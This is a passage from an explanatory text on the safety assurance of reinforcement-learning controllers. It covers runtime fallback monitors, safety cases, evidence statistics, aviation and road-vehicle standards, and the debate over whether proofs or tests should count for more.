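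Singletary and colleagues tested their blended system on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a learned policy. The pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the system completed all 14 test scenarios. But the g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the model of the aircraft's control response was too simple. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude limits as the balance between pilot and backup kept changing.

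Other tests paired learned policies with this kind of protection, but not on the real jet. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a simulation of the X-62A. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew drones in place of spacecraft.

### Why the fallback needs checking too

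The shuttle's backup stops within 1.6 metres only if the brakes deliver 1.25 metres per second squared on level track. On a 2 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces that to about 1.05, and the stop takes 1.9 metres. The shuttle would then stop 0.3 metres past the mark even if the backup took over exactly when the formula required. The backup's evidence therefore needs sorting along with the rest when the shuttle moves to the hospital. The policy and the monitor also share a speed sensor, so if the wheels lock on ice and the sensor reads zero, neither will act.

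A fallback also needs validation, since a planned response can itself do harm, as when the Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over.

Human fallbacks also make mistakes. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The software fix from November could not have prevented the assistant's mistake. To validate the remote assistants, Waymo would have to measure how often they answer such questions wrongly when they have the same video and time pressure as in service.

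### When there is no safe fallback

In some states H is negative, and the backup can't keep the system safe. If the shuttle is travelling at 3 metres per second when the signal arrives, the backup needs up to 3.6 metres and has only 3. Aircraft have the same problem near a boundary. The backup manoeuvre on the X-62A is a level turn with radius V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 75 degrees, the radius is about 1.1 kilometres. This turn subjects the pilot to about 3.9 g, so under a 4 g limit the aircraft can't turn much more tightly. If it is flying straight at a boundary less than 1.1 kilometres away, it will cross it.

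Few systems have a fallback as harmless as the satellite's, which was to switch the controller off. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a fast lane is hazardous, and stopping in a junction can block an ambulance. CBS News reports that Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

The remaining option is to keep the system out of states from which no backup could recover it. The speed limiter does this for the shuttle, and Waymo did it by keeping its cars away from roads likely to flood and later by taking them off freeways. If these limits would prevent the system from doing its job, the engineers need a different vehicle, a different site, or a person at the controls who has enough time to act.

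## Judging whether the combined evidence is enough

Before the shuttle carries passengers, someone other than the engineer, perhaps a regulator or the site's owner, has to decide whether the proofs, simulation results, brake measurements, track records and tests of the monitor are enough to let it run. Engineers present this evidence in an *assurance case*, often called a safety case. It begins with the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and names the evidence for each. The standards body UL Standards & Engagement explains in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) that the claim has to concern a particular application in a specified environment. The shuttle's case for the first site therefore doesn't cover the hospital.

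### The shuttle's claims

Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with each claim in a box above the claims or evidence that support it. A diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) presents such a diagram for a system that keeps learning in service. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others: its current configuration is safe, it can change its configuration safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is safe. The shuttle's weights are frozen, so safe reconfiguration matters only when the engineers update the software.

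*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) turns this kind of argument into an iterative procedure, with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision as its example. For the shuttle at its first site, the main claims could be:

| Claim | Evidence from verification | Evidence from validation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres and 1.5 m/s² are the right limits | None | Survey of the crossing, rides with passengers |
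| The list of hazards is complete | None | Hazard analysis, review by drivers and attendants |
| The brakes deliver at least 84% and the signal arrives without delay | None | Brake and radio measurements |
| The policy obeys the braking limit at every speed from 0 to 2 m/s | Proof about the network | Tests at some speeds |
| If the brakes deliver at least 84%, the shuttle always stops within 3 metres | Closed-loop proof | Simulated stops and track stops |
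| The onboard program behaves like the network in the proof | Comparison of outputs on the real processor | None |
| The backup can always stop the shuttle in time | Proof of the switching rule | A few staged handovers |

Without validation, there would be no evidence for the limits, the list of hazards or the condition of the brakes. The proof of the stopping distance would still be correct, but nobody would know whether it applied to the real shuttle. Without verification, the claims about "every speed" and "always" would rest on samples. The claim about the backup would rest on very few samples, because a good policy hardly ever triggers it. The weakest entry in the table is the completeness of the hazard list, because a review can find a missing hazard but can't show that none is missing.

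Real cases combine the same kinds of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified parts of the closed loop and the neural networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar images. They validated their models in simulation. To allow for uncertain surroundings, they also added runtime monitors and calculated reachability during the mission.

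### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the first stage is one shuttle making 200 stops a day, and the operator accepts at most one overshoot in 10,000 stops, or about one every 50 days. The shuttle can overshoot a stop only if something the case relies on fails during that stop. The probability of an overshoot is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of those failures.

If everything else holds perfectly, the proof shows that the shuttle can overshoot only when the brakes deliver less than about 83 per cent. From 20 measurements, the engineer's best estimate is that this happens once in 20,000 stops, which meets the target. But the confidence interval extends to once in 260, so the evidence is not enough. About 1,000 measurements with the same spread would bring the worse end of the interval to once in 10,000, which would still leave no allowance for late signals or sensor faults.

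Without the proof, the brake measurements wouldn't show how far the shuttle travels. The engineer would need about 30,000 clean stops, which would take this shuttle 150 days. However, the reduction in testing depends on the assumption that braking follows a normal distribution, and 1,000 measurements are too few to check that assumption well for events that happen once in 10,000 stops. Without it, she would also need about 30,000 brake measurements, although she could make them much faster on a test bench.

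The case also has to remain true after approval, and Bragg and Habli note that confidence in a safety argument falls if the predictions behind it stop holding. The shuttle's monitor can record the share of the commanded braking that the brakes deliver. If the average is 95 per cent, about 67 of a week's 1,400 stops should fall below 90 per cent. If wear lowers the average to 94, about 128 should, and an engineer would notice the increase within a week. The overshoot rate would then be about one in 5,300, nearly twice the target, but the first overshoot would take about four weeks on average to appear.

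### What aviation regulators require

Aviation's software standards assume that people wrote the code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace code to requirements and measure how much of the code their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these methods fail for neural networks. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. For instance, one test at 2 metres per second activates both of the shuttle's units but doesn't measure the braking rate at 0.5 metres per second.

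The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this with *learning assurance*, which means systematic work to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. The work follows a W-shaped process, which EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, set out in a 2020 report. Ordinary development has the shape of a V, going down from requirements to code and then up through tests of larger and larger parts. The W adds another V for the learned part. Applied to the shuttle, the steps would be:

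1. Write the requirements and the operating domain for the policy, and validate that they are correct, complete and suitable.
2. Collect training and test data, and check that they cover the domain.
3. Train the policy and freeze it.
4. Verify the trained policy against its requirements.
5. Convert it into onboard software, and verify that it still behaves like the trained policy.
6. Install it in the shuttle, and verify the whole system against the original requirements.

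Reinforcement learning fits this process badly because the policy generates its own data during training, so nobody can check the data in advance as step 2 requires. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only if training finishes before the system enters service. EASA also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B, which cover failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous.

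In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Separately, the agency has proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on these specifications closed in March and that a second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, is still to come.

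The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. Collins deliberately chose a function that has the low assurance level D and leaves the final decision to the pilot.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is preparing a common standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States (AS6983 in some older papers). The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), show that in August 2025 it was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. By late October 2026, the target had slipped to 31 December, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft. The first issue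 will cover supervised learning up to level C and leave reinforcement learning to the second.

### Safety Nets

Some learned controllers can meet EASA's objectives by exhaustive checking. One example is the German Aerospace Center's compressed version of the HCAS and VCAS collision-avoidance tables, in which networks reproduce the tables and stored corrections cover the grid points the networks get wrong. In flight, this design, called a Safety Net, rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest grid point, then uses the stored correction if there is one and the network's advice otherwise.

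| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Checking every grid point also satisfies an EASA requirement for a numerical limit on how much worse a model does on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical theory usually gives very loose limits for large networks, but here the difference is zero because Christensen and colleagues checked every input the system can receive. Even a badly trained network would meet the requirement this way, though it would need more corrections.

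However, the Safety Net's advice can match the table and still be bad. If the table's advice were to turn into the other aircraft's path, the Safety Net would give the same advice.

Rounding also introduces error. HCAS has 41 values for each angle, about 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can change an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, an error that large misplaces the other aircraft by nearly 800 feet sideways, and a separation of 500 feet counts as a near collision. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so the Safety Net's advice can differ from theirs at those points. Bak and Tran's backward search could check the rounded system as a closed loop, since it also relies on rounding.

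This method could work for few learned policies because it needs a complete table of correct answers. The shuttle has such a table for one variable, but a quadrotor with twelve variables does not. HCAS and VCAS are also simplified systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the full system for unmanned aircraft would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for one part of HCAS.

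### Standards for road vehicles

A car can cause an accident without any broken component, as the Uber car did in Tempe. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers such hazards, which arise when a specification is inadequate or when a working system performs too poorly, for example when a sensor can't detect objects in fog. The standard isn't intended for established functions such as airbags, for which ISO considers existing methods sufficient.

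UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It also covers people's contribution to safety outside normal driving, such as maintenance. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so developers have to justify their own. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles, including their training data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

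| Document | Status | Does it cover reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 as guidance | Not fully |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026, comments closed 12 August | Yes |
| EASA specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed 10 November 2025, not yet adopted | Reinforcement learning guidance is still at the concept-paper stage |
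| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | No, a separate study is due in mid-2027 |
| ISO 21448 | Published June 2022, ISO has a second edition in working draft | Not limited to one technique |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Not limited to one technique |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Covers AI in general |

The EASA dates come from a paper presented to a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). Developers of road vehicles therefore have published standards to follow, though the standards leave many decisions to developers. Developers of an aircraft policy trained by reinforcement learning have only a proposal and need to agree with the regulator on the evidence.

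### Should proofs or tests count for more?

Some engineers argue that proofs give false comfort and that tests should be the main evidence. Engineers often simplify the plant or shrink the operating domain so that a proof will finish, and a reader who sees "verified" may not notice how little the proof covers. For example, CORA's developers verified the cart-pole system only after cutting its set of starting states to less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

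Tests on real machines suggest that proofs and simulations are not enough on their own. Ivanov and colleagues' verified racing-car networks were no safer than the unverified ones in a hallway with its reflective surfaces covered, and Curcio and colleagues' drone controller failed in the wind even though it had been proved stable. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical testbed revealed the limits of the hardware.

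Other engineers argue that tests can never support the claims people base on them. A critical system may need a failure rate so low that showing it would take thousands of years of testing. Tests can also miss failures that occur under ideal conditions. When aircraft were losing vertical separation, Bak and Tran's backward search found near collisions that most of their simulation batches missed.

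Tests are also slow to repeat. After retraining the policy, an engineer can rerun a proof in minutes or hours, but the shuttle would need another 150 days to repeat its 30,000 stops.

These arguments concern different failures. A few runs in the unmodified hallway were enough to reveal the wrong assumption about the racing car's laser rays. The aircraft's near collisions were rare but followed from equations that the researchers already had, so computation was the better way to find them. An engineer should therefore run a few hardware tests before spending months on a proof whose assumptions may be false. Once the assumptions have held in those tests, a proof is more useful than another thousand similar runs.

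Regulators generally expect both testing and analysis. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants to EASA typically need extensive tests on varied data as well as theoretical analysis, and that the use of formal methods as accepted evidence for neural networks is still being explored. For ordinary avionics software, the DO-333 supplement to DO-178C already lets formal proofs replace some tests, but engineers must still run tests on the real computer. The FAA worries that the draft joint standard emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the finished system too little. That concern is reasonable because a well-documented training process can't replace proofs or tests of the policy that will run.

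Neither approach reliably finds a failure that is both rare and missing from the model, such as a wheel that locks on ice once in a million stops. Regulators limit possible harm by keeping learned components out of the most critical functions for now. The shuttle's operator can also limit harm by not running it in freezing weather until the engineers have tested it on ice.
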